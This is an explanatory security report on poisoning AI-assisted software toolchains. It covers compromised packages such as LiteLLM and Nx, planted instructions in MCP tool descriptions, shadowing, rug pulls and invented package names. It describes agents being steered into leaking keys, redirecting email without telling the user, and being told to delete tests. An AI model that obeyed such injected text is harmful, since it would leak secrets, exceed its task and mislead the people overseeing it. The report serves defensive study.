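# Tool poisoning of AI-assisted toolchains: how compromised packages, data and prompt templates mislead automated systems

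## What feeds an AI-assisted toolchain and what it means to poison it

An AI-assisted toolchain is a series of programs that build, test or release software, using a language model to read inputs, make decisions or run commands. Tool poisoning means corrupting any component that feeds the toolchain, such as a code package, tool description, prompt template, dataset or test report. The attacker changes something the toolchain takes in from elsewhere, not the model or the user's request.

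Most of what a toolchain takes in comes from elsewhere. A typical program relies on dependencies, which are packages of code written by other people. It usually downloads them from a registry, a public service such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Companies test and release their software through a CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipeline, a set of automated jobs that start whenever a programmer changes the code or at a scheduled time. These jobs often need passwords and the keys for publishing new versions, so malicious code running inside a pipeline could steal them.

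Language models now do some of the work in these pipelines. In June, GitHub, which hosts code and runs pipelines for its users, opened a public preview of a service in which coding agents sort bug reports and analyse failed test runs (GitHub, 2026). The programmer describes the job in ordinary language, and the service compiles the description into a standard pipeline file. One of GitHub's own agents, CI Doctor, investigates failed runs and opens a report with a diagnosis. According to GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* (2026), 9 of the 13 code changes it had proposed by January were merged.

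### How an agent works

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools and acting on the results. The model only turns text into more text, and an ordinary program around it does everything else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives before it produces its next output. This includes standing instructions, a list of the available tools with a description of each, some facts about the working folder, and the user's request. The model then produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder. If it requests a call, the program executes it, appends the result to the context as text, and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer, which can take hundreds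 of rounds for a single task.

Each new prompt in Codex contains the whole of the previous one, so a sentence that enters the context in the third round is still there in the fortieth unless Codex has condensed the conversation to save space. Codex labels each piece of text with a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it. But the labels only guide the model, and no program stops a low-priority sentence from influencing what the model does next.

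Some of the text in the model's context comes from strangers. Codex has a few built-in tools, such as one that runs shell commands, and users add others, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides an MCP system into a host, the application a person uses; a client inside the host that maintains the connection; and a server, the outside program that offers the tools. The client requests a list of tools from the server, which returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of its inputs. The client places this text in the model's context. When the model selects a tool, the client sends the call to the server and brings back the result.

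The description is free text. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, note that the protocol doesn't limit its length or restrict its content. They also read the code of eleven popular agent frameworks and found that none checked descriptions before passing them to the model. According to Bolin, the sandbox that restricts Codex's access to files and the network covers only Codex's own shell tool, so tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. The protocol is now widely used, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month for the protocol's developer kits, after a fourfold rise during the year.

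### A shop's nightly pipeline

An imaginary online shop tests its website every night. The pipeline starts on a rented machine and installs the packages it needs, including a library that generates fake customers, addresses and orders. The tests send these orders through the shop's checkout. A script then summarizes the output, listing the number of tests that passed, the names of those that failed, and the error messages. A prompt template, which is reusable prompt text with blanks for a program to fill in, combines this summary with the shop's instructions for judging it. A model reads the completed prompt and chooses whether to ship the new version, file a bug, or run a repair command and test again.

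The model is thus the shop's release gate, the rule or model that decides whether tested software may ship. It files bugs through an MCP server that the bug tracker's maker runs. The machine holds the key for publishing the website and the password to a test database, and nobody is awake while it runs.

The shop's own staff wrote rather little of what passes through this pipeline on a given night.

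| Input | Who writes it | What reads or executes it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-data library and other packages | Outside maintainers, who publish through a registry | The pipeline's machine executes the code | During installation and testing |
| Test data | The library, or whoever compiled a downloaded dataset | The tests | During testing |
| Test results and logs | The test programs, and any package that prints text while they run | The summary script, then the model | After testing |
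| Prompt template | The shop's staff, or an outsider whose template they copied | The model | Before every decision |
| Description of the bug-tracker tool | The operator of the MCP server | The model | When the agent starts, before any decision |
| Reply from the bug-tracker tool | The same operator, or anyone who can write in the tracker | The model | After each call |

### Two routes to harm

Poisoned code runs directly, with whatever permissions the pipeline has, while poisoned text or data causes harm only when something reads it and it changes the conclusion of the model or the release gate. *AI Agent Tool*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, similarly distinguishes malicious code in a poisoned tool from a prompt injection, which is text that gets a model to follow instructions in material it was only meant to read or use. Data can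 also mislead without containing any instruction, which matters a good deal in testing.

If an attacker took over the shop's test-data library, the crudest attack would be to publish a new version that copies the publishing key and sends it to the attacker during installation. The pipeline would run the attacker's commands, and the model would play no part. The compromise of LiteLLM, a Python library that many programs use to call language models, showed that this threat is real. The same code could also cause a wrong decision. Because it runs on the machine where the tests write their results, it could change three failures in the results file to passes. The script would then summarise the file correctly and the model would read the summary correctly, but the shop would still release a broken checkout.

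The attacker could instead leave the machine alone and change only what the library generates. Suppose the new version of the checkout charges customers twice whenever they use two discount codes. If the library stops generating test orders with two codes, every test will genuinely pass. Refusing injected instructions would not help the model here, because there are none. Alternatively, the attacker could have the library add a line to the error messages saying that the failures are well known and harmless, hoping the model will ship the new version anyway.

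Text can also lead to command execution, because the agent has a tool that runs repair commands. An error message might name a command as the standard fix for the failure. If the model accepts this and requests the command, the surrounding program executes it with the agent's permissions. In *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, Gumbley and Ryan call it context poisoning when a malicious reply from a tool steers the assistant, and escalation of privilege when the assistant then executes harmful commands.

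Shaikh and Montaruli showed that poisoned text in a tool's description can cause an agent to send network requests. They planted a secret in a folder, connected each agent to a legitimate MCP server and a malicious one, and gave it a harmless task. Earlier benchmarks had mostly counted how often a model wrote the call the attacker wanted. Shaikh and Montaruli also ran a server that stood in for the attacker's and logged what reached it. A request arrived in 742 of 9,215 valid trials (about 8%), and in 255 of those trials it carried the secret. The rates differed enormously between models, so the 8% figure doesn't predict the rate for any particular pipeline.

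A package can do damage by either route, as two real cases involving testing libraries show. In January 2022, new versions of two JavaScript libraries, faker and colors, contained infinite loops that hung any program that ran them. Faker generates made-up data, much as the shop's library does. In May 2026, version 1.10.0 of jqwik, a Java testing library, began printing a line during test runs that told AI agents to ignore their instructions and delete the tests. *protestware for coding agents* (2026) explains that the library then printed control characters that erase the line from a live terminal, but anything that captured the output, such as a pipeline log or a coding agent, received the line in full. The package did nothing else, so the tests would be deleted only if something reading the output followed the instruction.

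The maintainer, Johannes Link, meant it as an open protest against generative AI. In *The Jqwik Anti-AI Affair* (2026), he says that the change was never hidden and points to the warnings he put in the release notes and the user guide. Jqwik's release shows that a line can reach an agent's context this way, but not that any agent obeyed it. This channel is still hard to guard. Security scanners look for things like installation scripts, network calls and disguised code, and jqwik's new version contained nothing of the kind. It also came from the legitimate maintainer through the normal build, so checking its origin would have found nothing wrong.

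The routes need different protections. A package can steal the publishing key even if the model resists injected instructions. Locking down the machine might keep the key safe, but the model could still ship the double-charging checkout.

### What the attacker controls and wants

The shop's attacker controls one upstream component. They cannot change the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) or the user's request. Shaikh and Montaruli make nearly the same assumptions. Their attacker runs a malicious MCP server and can write its tool descriptions, input specifications and replies, but cannot change the system prompt, the user's messages, the framework's code or the weights. These limits apply at the start of an attack, but once poisoned code is running on the shop's machine, it may well be able to edit the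 files that hold the prompt template or the agent's own program.

An attacker can gain control of one component fairly easily by publishing it and waiting for people to install it. MITRE's *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool* lists where this can happen: code-hosting sites, package registries such as npm, hubs for sharing agent tools, and remote servers that users connect to. An attacker can also take over a component that people already trust. Huang and colleagues allow for both, and they assume that users approve tool calls without reading them closely, out of fatigue, though a nightly pipeline runs with no user watching.

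One poisoned component is enough because the agent's tools share a context. The Model Context Protocol project's post on tool annotations (2026) treats risk as a property of the whole session, since users routinely combine tools from several servers. The shop's bug-tracker tool can only file bugs, but the model reads its description along with that of the tool that runs repair commands before it chooses between them.

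Attackers may want several things from this position:

- **Secrets**, such as the publishing key or customer data.
- **Unauthorised actions**, such as deleting files or changing code.
- **A false verdict**, so that the shop ships software it should have held back, or holds back software it should have shipped.
- **Persistence**, meaning influence that outlasts the run in which it began.

Shaikh and Montaruli list secrets, unauthorised actions and persistence, but they concentrate on theft because it leaves a clear trace, a request arriving at a server they control. A false verdict leaves no such trace, because a bug that an attacker steered past the tests looks like any other bug the tests missed. Experiments on theft therefore reveal little about how easily a release gate can go wrong. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* puts persistence first, and describes attackers altering tools already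 in use to keep a long-term hold on an agent's decisions. In the shop, an injected instruction might lead the agent to edit the prompt template. Even if the staff removed the bad library the next morning, the following night's run would still start from the poisoned template.

### The two senses of "tool poisoning"

The term "tool poisoning" began with a narrower meaning. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced it in April 2025 for malicious instructions inside the descriptions of MCP tools, which the model reads in full and the user usually does not see. Researchers then adopted the term, as *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) recounts. Huang and colleagues use it for instructions in any of a tool's metadata, including its parameters. *MCP-38* (2026), a list of threats to MCP systems, uses the more exact name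 "tool description poisoning". The shorter "description poisoning" is the better label for this narrow sense.

The wide sense covers the tool's behaviour as well as its description. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks, defines tool poisoning in its draft list for MCP as the compromise of tools, plugins or their outputs to manipulate a model. MITRE's definition includes hidden logic and redirected outputs. OWASP lists tampering with dependencies and prompt injection separately, but that division is hard to maintain for a pipeline. The shop's test-data library is a dependency, what it generates is a tool's output, and a line it prints can be a prompt injection, so a single bad release could fall under three headings. It makes more sense to count the corruption of any component that feeds the toolchain as tool poisoning. With this definition, published figures for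 "tool poisoning" usually cover only part of the problem, since most of the research measures text that MCP servers supply.

Ordinary prompt injection works through material that an agent encounters during a task, typically a web page or an email. The tool that fetches the material can itself be uncompromised. A poisoned component is part of the agent's toolchain, and the agent loads it whether or not it is relevant to the task. Shaikh and Montaruli observe that a poisoned description reaches the model before the agent begins any task.

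The categories overlap. Invariant Labs classes description poisoning as a form of indirect prompt injection, which arrives through something other than the user's own message. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* applies the term to hidden instructions in anything a coding agent reads, from the repository to its connected tools. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* is a borderline case because it concerns documents that an attacker leaves where an agent's tool will retrieve them. The shop's bug tracker shows the difference. If a customer writes an instruction to the model into a complaint and the tracker passes it along, that is ordinary prompt injection through a tool that works as it should. It is description poisoning if the operator of the MCP server puts the instruction in the tool's description, where the model will read it every night whether or not a customer has complained.

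## Compromised packages, build tools and editor extensions

To attack the shop through its test-data library, an attacker must first be able to publish the library or something that passes for it. Imitating it is easy, since the attacker can register a package with a similar name and wait for somebody to mistype the real one. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* on two attacks in March 2026, most malware on the registry arrives as new packages, hidden among the 700 to 800 projects created there every day. The two attacks were of a more dangerous kind, in which the attacker inserts malicious code into a package that many people already use. Attackers get in through a project's repository, release process or accounts, or use keys stolen from its developers' machines.

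The most important key is the publishing token, a string of characters that the package registry accepts in place of a password. Anyone who has it can upload a new version of a package under its trusted name.

Pipelines then fetch the new version automatically. A program lists the packages it needs, and unless the list fixes exact versions, the installer usually takes the newest ones that fit. It does the same for the packages those packages need, so the shop may receive code from a project none of its staff has heard of.

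Malicious code in a package can start running at several points. Some packages contain scripts that the installer runs during installation. Other malicious code runs when a program imports, or loads, the package. Python also executes certain lines in any .pth files it finds in the folder of installed packages each time it starts. If the shop's test-data library contained a malicious .pth file, the code would run in every Python process that used the same installation, perhaps including the script that summarises the test results. It would run on a machine that holds the publishing key, even on nights when no test used the library.

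### March 2026: a hijacked scanner

Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM twice in 2026. Developers can use LiteLLM as a Python library or run it as a gateway, a server that passes a whole organisation's requests to models from many companies. According to PyPI, the package is usually installed 15 to 20 million times a week.

The March attack started with another program, Trivy, which Aqua Security makes to scan software for known weaknesses. According to Trend Micro, someone exploited a badly configured job in Trivy's own pipeline in late February. The job used a GitHub trigger that can give an outsider's proposed change access to the project's secrets, and the intruder stole a bot account's token. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and began replacing its credentials, but it did not replace them all at once. In a later analysis, it conceded that the attackers might have seen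 the new ones too.

On 19 March a group known as TeamPCP used credentials that still worked to rewrite the release tags of Trivy's GitHub Action, the component that runs the scanner in GitHub pipelines. A tag is a label for a version, and anyone with sufficient rights can move it to different code. Trend Micro counts 76 of 77 tags moved, while BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* counts 75 of 76, so nearly everyone who requested a version by its tag received the attackers' code. The group also released a malicious version of the scanner itself, 0.69.4.

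LiteLLM's pipeline ran on a different service, CircleCI, and picked up that new release. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim of TeamPCP's ongoing supply chain attack*, one step downloaded the latest version of Trivy, a security scanner, on every run without comparing it with a known checksum. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that all the pipeline's steps shared one environment, so Trivy could read the long-lived credentials stored there. These credentials allowed publishing to PyPI and to the registries for Docker images, which are packaged copies of a program with everything it needs to run.

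According to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. They uploaded both directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's repository and pipeline. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* points out that the source code on GitHub was clean throughout, so a customer who inspected only the repository would have found nothing wrong.

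HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) found that the malicious code in LiteLLM 1.82.7 ran when a program imported the gateway module, while 1.82.8 added a .pth file that ran it whenever Python started. PyPI's description, that the malware ran on installation, is therefore imprecise. For 1.82.8, the difference hardly matters in a pipeline, because another Python process usually starts within seconds of installation.

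According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware searched for environment variables, SSH keys (which give access to remote machines), cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords. It encrypted what it found and sent it to an address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own.

A mistake by the attackers exposed the compromise. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how the .pth file launched a new Python process, which read the same file and launched another, until developer Callum McMahon's machine ran out of memory. That gave him a reason to investigate. McMahon had not chosen to install LiteLLM. According to his account for his company, FutureSearch, an MCP plugin running inside Cursor, an AI code editor, had pulled it in as a dependency.

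### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

LiteLLM's *Security Update* says the malicious versions were on PyPI for about 40 minutes, and Dholakia and Jaff give the same figure. PyPI reports a total exposure of 2 hours 32 minutes after rounding, with 1 hour 19 minutes from the upload to the first report and another 1 hour 12 minutes to the quarantine. Other accounts give about three hours, which is closer to PyPI's figure.

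The attack cannot have lasted only 40 minutes, and PyPI's figure of two and a half hours appears to be right. Integrity360 reports that FutureSearch discovered the attack at 11:48 UTC, 69 minutes after the first upload. The download counts also support PyPI's figure. PyPI recorded more than 119,000 downloads during the attack, or roughly 780 a minute over two and a half hours. LiteLLM normally gets around 1,700 a minute, from which PyPI infers that 40 to 50% of installations did not pin a version and took the newest. Over 40 minutes, the same downloads would have come to nearly 3,000 a minute, well above the package's normal traffic from all its users.

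A third figure comes from LiteLLM, which told customers that anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC might be affected. The company and PyPI had deleted the files by 16:00, but PyPI's quarantine had made them unavailable long before then.

Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image were not affected, because its build pinned the versions of its dependencies and did not use the compromised packages.

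### October 2026: the project's own pipeline

The second attack also began with a credential that staff should have cancelled. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace it to 27 May, when a configuration file containing a master key went into one of the company's public repositories. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the file and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but they never cancelled the master key.

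The master key opened an installation of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, a system for running AI agents that propose changes to code. Jensen and Wang call the platform experimental, though Dholakia and Jaffer had presented it that spring, in *May Townhall Updates*, as "our biggest bet yet". The agents needed a GitHub token to submit their changes, and the company had given the platform one from its GitHub organisation owner's account rather than one with narrow rights. On 10 October the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and took the token, which gave full control of every repository. GitHub treats such a token as having already passed two-factor authentication, so it did not ask for a second factor before sensitive changes.

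The attacker then added jobs to internal repositories that ran in the pipelines and sent out any secrets they could reach, including the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain Attack*, found traces of such jobs from eleven days before the malicious release, so the company might have caught the intruder in that time.

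Publishing took more work. The attacker first proposed a change that would make the release repository fetch LiteLLM from a malicious repository, but could not get the approvals. They then used the owner's token to switch off the protections and pushed the change through. Releases had also required one authorised engineer to start them and a special account, locked to a physical device in the office, to approve them. Earlier the same week, LiteLLM had relaxed that rule to ship fixes faster, so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

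LiteLLM's pipeline then built, signed and published version 1.107.0. The package was available on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC on 21 October and the Docker images from 11:46 to 14:20, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026). Staff learned of the release shortly before 13:00. The images stayed up longer because the company had to wake the people with access to the Docker registry. This time the official images were also compromised, because the attacker controlled the process that made them. General labels such as "latest" pointed to the malicious build. Customers of the private enterprise release were unaffected.

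Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, identifies two malicious components, a credential stealer and a backdoor, that both ran every time Python started. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, describe how the release could load further code from a remote machine. The attacker could therefore send any code they chose to an infected computer later, and deleting the stolen keys would not have been enough to clean it.

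Early accounts of the break-in differ from Jensen and Wang's. According to the Korean report, the company first believed that the attacker had found a developer's token in the logs of a LiteLLM installation exposed to the internet. Jensen and Wang wrote after the investigation and say that some of the earlier statements were wrong or incomplete, so their account is more reliable.

It is hard to say how many organisations lost anything in the two attacks. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites a count by the security company Wiz of about 49,000 downloads in October. However, one pipeline can download a package many times in an hour, and a download does not show that any secrets left the machine. CloudSEK, another security company, has published figures of 2,500 organisations and 434,000 pipelines, but these are its reconstruction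 of how many were exposed, not a count of confirmed breaches.

A two-and-a-half-hour attack would catch about one in ten pipelines that run once a day at a random hour. But both malicious releases went out in the early morning in California, so a team there that ran its tests at five in the morning and took the newest LiteLLM would have installed the malicious version both times.

### Why the hardening after March did not stop October

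LiteLLM rebuilt its release process in the spring. Dholakia and Jaff planned separate environments for tests, security scans and publishing, fixed versions for the pipeline's dependencies, and short-lived publishing credentials in place of permanent ones. The company also added signatures and, it said, a record of how each release was built, so that users could check that it came from LiteLLM.

These measures addressed the March attack quite well, since an outsider had stolen a permanent token and uploaded files that the project had never built. But the October attacker had an owner's authority over the project and could have the new process build something else.

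| Measure | What it prevents | Why it failed in October |
|---|---|---|
| Separate environments | A compromised scanner reading the publishing keys | The attacker entered through the GitHub account of the organisation's owner |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | Someone reusing a stolen PyPI token | The attacker needed no PyPI token, because LiteLLM's pipeline did the publishing |
| Signatures and build records | Uploads from outside the pipeline, and later tampering | The malicious version really did come out of the pipeline |
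| Approval from a device in the office | Release by someone who holds only stolen tokens | LiteLLM had relaxed the rule that week |

The attacker's access to an owner's token was a more serious failure than the relaxed approval rule. That failure lay in an agent system outside the release process the company had been hardening. Jensen and Wang note that an attacker with an owner's token could have loosened or removed the rule themselves. They think the attacker used separate identities mainly to avoid drawing attention in the audit logs.

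According to LiteLLM's *17 posts tagged with "incident-report"*, the company has signed its releases without a stored key since November. This leaves attackers one less key to steal, but either kind of signature confirms where a release came from, and would still have confirmed the origin of 1.107.0. Pinning versions or waiting a few days before accepting new ones protected users better, since both malicious releases were gone within hours.

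### Why attackers want the gateway

A compromised LiteLLM installation is more valuable to an attacker than most other compromised packages. Organisations use LiteLLM as a gateway that stores their keys to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other providers in one database, so that each program doesn't need its own copies. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* describes LiteLLM as the one dependency that "sits on every LLM credential in the organization".

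The October malware used this. Endor Labs' *LiteLLM 1.107.0 Compromised* reports that the malware took the providers' keys stored in the gateway and ran even when no program imported LiteLLM. Cornelißen's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) also lists tokens for AI coding tools, passwords saved in browsers and the credentials that cloud services issue to a rented machine.

Access to AI models seems to have been a major goal of the attacker. Jensen and Wang found that the intruder in LiteLLM's own systems looked mainly for keys to model providers. Martin reports that within about four and a half hours of the upload, someone was trying customers' stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models each account could use.

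A gateway also carries every question to a model and every answer back. If the shop's release gate reached its model through LiteLLM, malicious code there could change the answer from "file a bug" to "ship", even if the model's original answer was correct and based on accurate test results. None of the published accounts describes altered answers, and there is evidence only that the 2026 releases were used for theft. But code with this much access could have altered answers, and the attacker could have used the October backdoor to deliver such code later.

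### Packages that spread by themselves

Stolen credentials often include publishing tokens, which attackers can use to compromise more packages. PyPI describes this happening in the March attacks, when the hijacked scanner led to malicious releases of both LiteLLM and telnyx, a package for a telephone service. The telnyx releases stayed up for 3 hours 42 minutes.

A worm automates the cycle. Its code runs on a developer's machine or in a pipeline, finds a publishing token, identifies the other packages that token controls, and publishes infected versions of them. Anyone who installs one of those versions can then spread the worm. The first large-scale npm worm of this kind, Shai-Hulud, spread in September 2025. The US cybersecurity agency CISA said it compromised more than 500 packages.

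Others followed in 2026. According to Integrity360, the group behind the Trivy attack released a worm called CanisterWorm into npm between 20 and 23 March, just before it targeted LiteLLM. On 11 May, an attack named Mini Shai-Hulud released malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including the Python client of the model company Mistral AI. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly instead of using the client. In August, a worm was found in a code generator for OpenAPI, a standard format for describing web services. Such generators write the code that one program uses to call another, so they tend to run where software is built, close to the tokens that a worm needs.

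Worms give defenders less time to respond. In March an attacker had to choose LiteLLM as a target and prepare a release for it, but a worm can spread to a package without anyone choosing it. The maintainers of a small library may be spreading a worm before they have heard of it.

### Attacks through and on agents' tools

On the evening of 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a widely used build system for JavaScript. They had stolen its npm token through a flaw in a GitHub job that used the same trigger as the job in Trivy's pipeline. During installation, a script collected tokens and checked the machine for the command-line agents Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent with permission prompts switched off and prompted it in ordinary language to list files that might contain wallets, keys or other secrets.

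The malware then posted the data it had gathered to public repositories under the victims' own GitHub accounts, where the security company GitGuardian counted 2,349 distinct secrets. How much the agents contributed is unclear, since ordinary code in the same script took GitHub and npm tokens without their help. An agent can use file names and contents to pick out what is worth taking on an unfamiliar machine, whereas conventional malware searches a list of places it carries with it. An agent's activity is also less conspicuous because the machine's owner installed it on purpose.

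In the Nx attack, malicious code used the model as a tool. The postmark-mcp case, a month later, involved a package made for agents to use, an MCP server on npm that let them send email through the service Postmark. Someone other than Postmark had copied the company's code and published fifteen versions that worked normally. The sixteenth, 1.0.16, added a single line that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to the attacker's address. Koi Security, which discovered the line, reported about 1,500 downloads a week and estimated that some 300 organisations were using the package, based on an assumption about how many downloads lead to real use.

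The postmark-mcp attack, which people often cite as the first real attack by tool poisoning, worked through a change in the tool's code rather than by tricking the model. The tool's description contained no instruction about the hidden copy, and the model called the right tool with the right message. A scan of the description would have found nothing, and neither would a test of how well the model resists injected instructions. The shop's bug-tracker tool could do the same thing, filing each bug correctly while sending a copy of the report elsewhere.

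### Editor extensions

Programmers often run agents inside a code editor, where extensions add new functions. An extension to an editor such as Visual Studio Code generally has the same access to files and the network as the editor itself, and the editor can update it without asking. The Nx attack reached some people through an extension called Nx Console, which fetched the newest version of Nx to check its version number. Just opening the editor while the compromised version was the newest could run the malicious script.

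In October 2025, Koi Security reported malware it called GlassWorm in Open VSX, a public registry from which Cursor and several other editors get extensions. Koi described it as a self-spreading worm with around 35,800 installations. The Eclipse Foundation, which runs the registry, agreed that the malware stole credentials that could help it reach more extensions, but denied that it spread on its own. The foundation also thought that automated downloads had inflated the installation count.

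A year later, in October 2026, a tampered version of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, appeared in Cursor's marketplace. Extensions that connect an editor to an agent are an attractive disguise for attackers because users expect them to read the whole project, run commands and exchange data with a remote server. Much of what a thief would do therefore looks like normal activity.

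The shop's nightly machine runs no editor. The risk reaches it through the staff, whose computers hold the credentials for changing the pipeline.

### Packages that models invent

Agents also change who decides what to install. A programmer who needs a library might compare a few and ask a colleague, while an agent that gets a missing-module error can pick a package, install it and continue within seconds. If the user has approved such commands in advance, no person reviews the choice.

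AI models that write code sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. To measure how often, Spracklen and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and checked the packages they recommended against lists of real ones. On average, 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. In all, the models invented 205,474 different package names.

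An attacker can register a package name that models invent and wait for someone to install it, a practice called "slopsquatting". This works only if models repeat the names they invent. To test this, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced a false name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. An attacker could therefore find promising names by asking a model common programming questions and noting which invented names recur.

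The models in that experiment are now old, and current ones may well invent fewer names, so the percentages are a poor guide to agents in use today. The evidence that invented names spread is better. In an earlier test, Bar Lanyado registered an empty package under a name that models kept recommending, and it drew more than 30,000 downloads in three months. In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security registered react-codeshift, a name that a model had apparently blended from those of two real tools. By then it had spread to more than 200 repositories, as people copied the agent instructions in which it first appeared. Both men were testing the danger and put no malware in their packages.

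If an agent makes up a package name, checking the registry before installing protects it only while that name is unregistered, because the installation fails and the mistake is obvious. Once an attacker registers the name, the check succeeds and the package installs normally, so the agent gets no error showing that it made the name up.

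## Malicious instructions in tool descriptions

A tool's description can contain an attack even if its code is harmless. In April 2025, two researchers at the security company Invariant Labs built an MCP server with a tool that only added two numbers. In the tool's description, they instructed the model to first read the user's private SSH key and the settings file where the code editor Cursor typically keeps credentials for other MCP servers. The model was then supposed to put the contents of both files in "sidenote", a line of text that the tool accepted along with the two numbers. They also instructed the model to explain the mathematics of addition to the user and not to mention the files.

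The researchers connected the server to Cursor, whose agent read the files and sent them in the tool call. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog showed a summary, and even the expanded view left out the key.

In this case, the model had to call the poisoned tool because the tool's input carried the stolen files out. A second experiment did not require such a call. Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server that could send email and a malicious one that again offered to add numbers. The adding tool's description falsely claimed that, for technical reasons, the email tool had to send all messages to one particular address, which was the attacker's. When the user asked for an email to somebody else, the agent sent it to the attacker and did not mention the change. Nobody had asked the agent to add anything, and a user looking at the record would have seen only calls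 to a trusted tool.

### How one tool's description affects another

When an agent starts, its MCP client loads the tool descriptions from every server into the model's context, along with any descriptions of the tools' individual inputs. *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this text typically goes into the system prompt. Text from a third party then sits among the operator's instructions, in the part of the context meant to carry the most weight.

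The model reads the tool descriptions as one continuous text, so a sentence in one tool's description can affect how the model uses another tool. Ignoring every remark about other tools would discard advice the model needs to use its tools properly. Shaikh and Montaruli found genuine descriptions on public servers that direct the model to a sibling tool, for instance one better suited to text files. The protocol has no field that separates such advice from an injected command.

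The harmful step can therefore go through a legitimate tool that already has the necessary permissions. Suppose the description of the shop's bug-tracker tool contained an instruction to run a certain command before every release. On a night when all the tests passed, the model would have no reason to call the tracker because there would be no bug to file. But it would have read the description when it started and could still run the command with its repair tool. Blocking calls to the tracker would not prevent this, and the command would look like an ordinary repair in the log.

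Malicious instructions in the descriptions of individual inputs work the same way but tend to matter slightly later, when the model has chosen a tool and is filling in the input values. A person who checks only the tool's main description can miss them.

### What a poisoned description can change

The most direct use of a poisoned description is to hijack a tool call, so that the model does something the user never asked for. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two forms. In the first, the user's request matches the poisoned tool. For example, a user asks for the time, and the clock tool's description requires the model to read a private key before using the tool. In the second, the poisoned tool poses as a background process, such as a security check, with a rule that supposedly applies to every file operation. The rule takes effect when the user asks for a new file,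 even though that request has nothing to do with the poisoned tool.

A description can also change only a parameter of the call, one of the values that the model fills in. The redirected email was an attack of this kind. The model still performs the action the user wanted, so there are fewer signs of an attack for the model or anyone reading the log to detect. Wang and colleagues found that changing parameters worked best, with an average success rate of 46.7%. Hijacking succeeded in 36.7% of cases when the user's request matched the poisoned tool and in 26.7% when the tool posed as a background process. In Shaikh and Montaruli's study, the class of attack with the highest rate, 51.9%, also involved parameters. However, that class had only about as many trials as a single scenario would produce, so the figure may reflect one well-written attack more than the whole class.

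In other attacks, the malicious tool imitates or overrides a trusted one. The attacker can give it the same name as a trusted tool. Some frameworks reject the duplicate or drop one of the two definitions, and if the attacker's definition remains, the malicious tool receives calls meant for the trusted one. The attacker can also give the malicious tool a different name and use its description to change how the model uses the trusted tool, which Invariant Labs calls "shadowing".

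All of these become harder to catch if the attacker waits. Some clients ask the user to approve a tool when installing it, but in a "rug pull", the server's operator changes the description after the user has approved it. The frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli tested request the tool list at most once per session, so a new description takes effect when the agent next starts. The shop's agent starts every night and loads whatever text the server returns, so a description that the staff read in March and found harmless may have changed by April. The attacker behind postmark-mcp used the same tactic but changed code instead of a description.

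### Making a model prefer the attacker's tool

An attacker may only need the model to choose their tool over a genuine one. The attacker's tool can then copy the data it receives or return a false result. A companion post to the 2025 disclosure, *mcp tool poisoning* (2025), noted that descriptions influence which tool a model chooses as well as how it behaves.

In *Spoofing the Toolbox*, Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) had one model repeatedly rewrite a tool's description and used another model's choices to identify which versions worked. They then tested the finished descriptions on models not used in the process. With ten tools to choose from, GPT-5 picked the attacker's tool instead of the genuine one in 92.13% of trials on one set of tasks and 90.07% on another. An earlier method, which rephrased descriptions to sound like advertising, never exceeded 51.06%.

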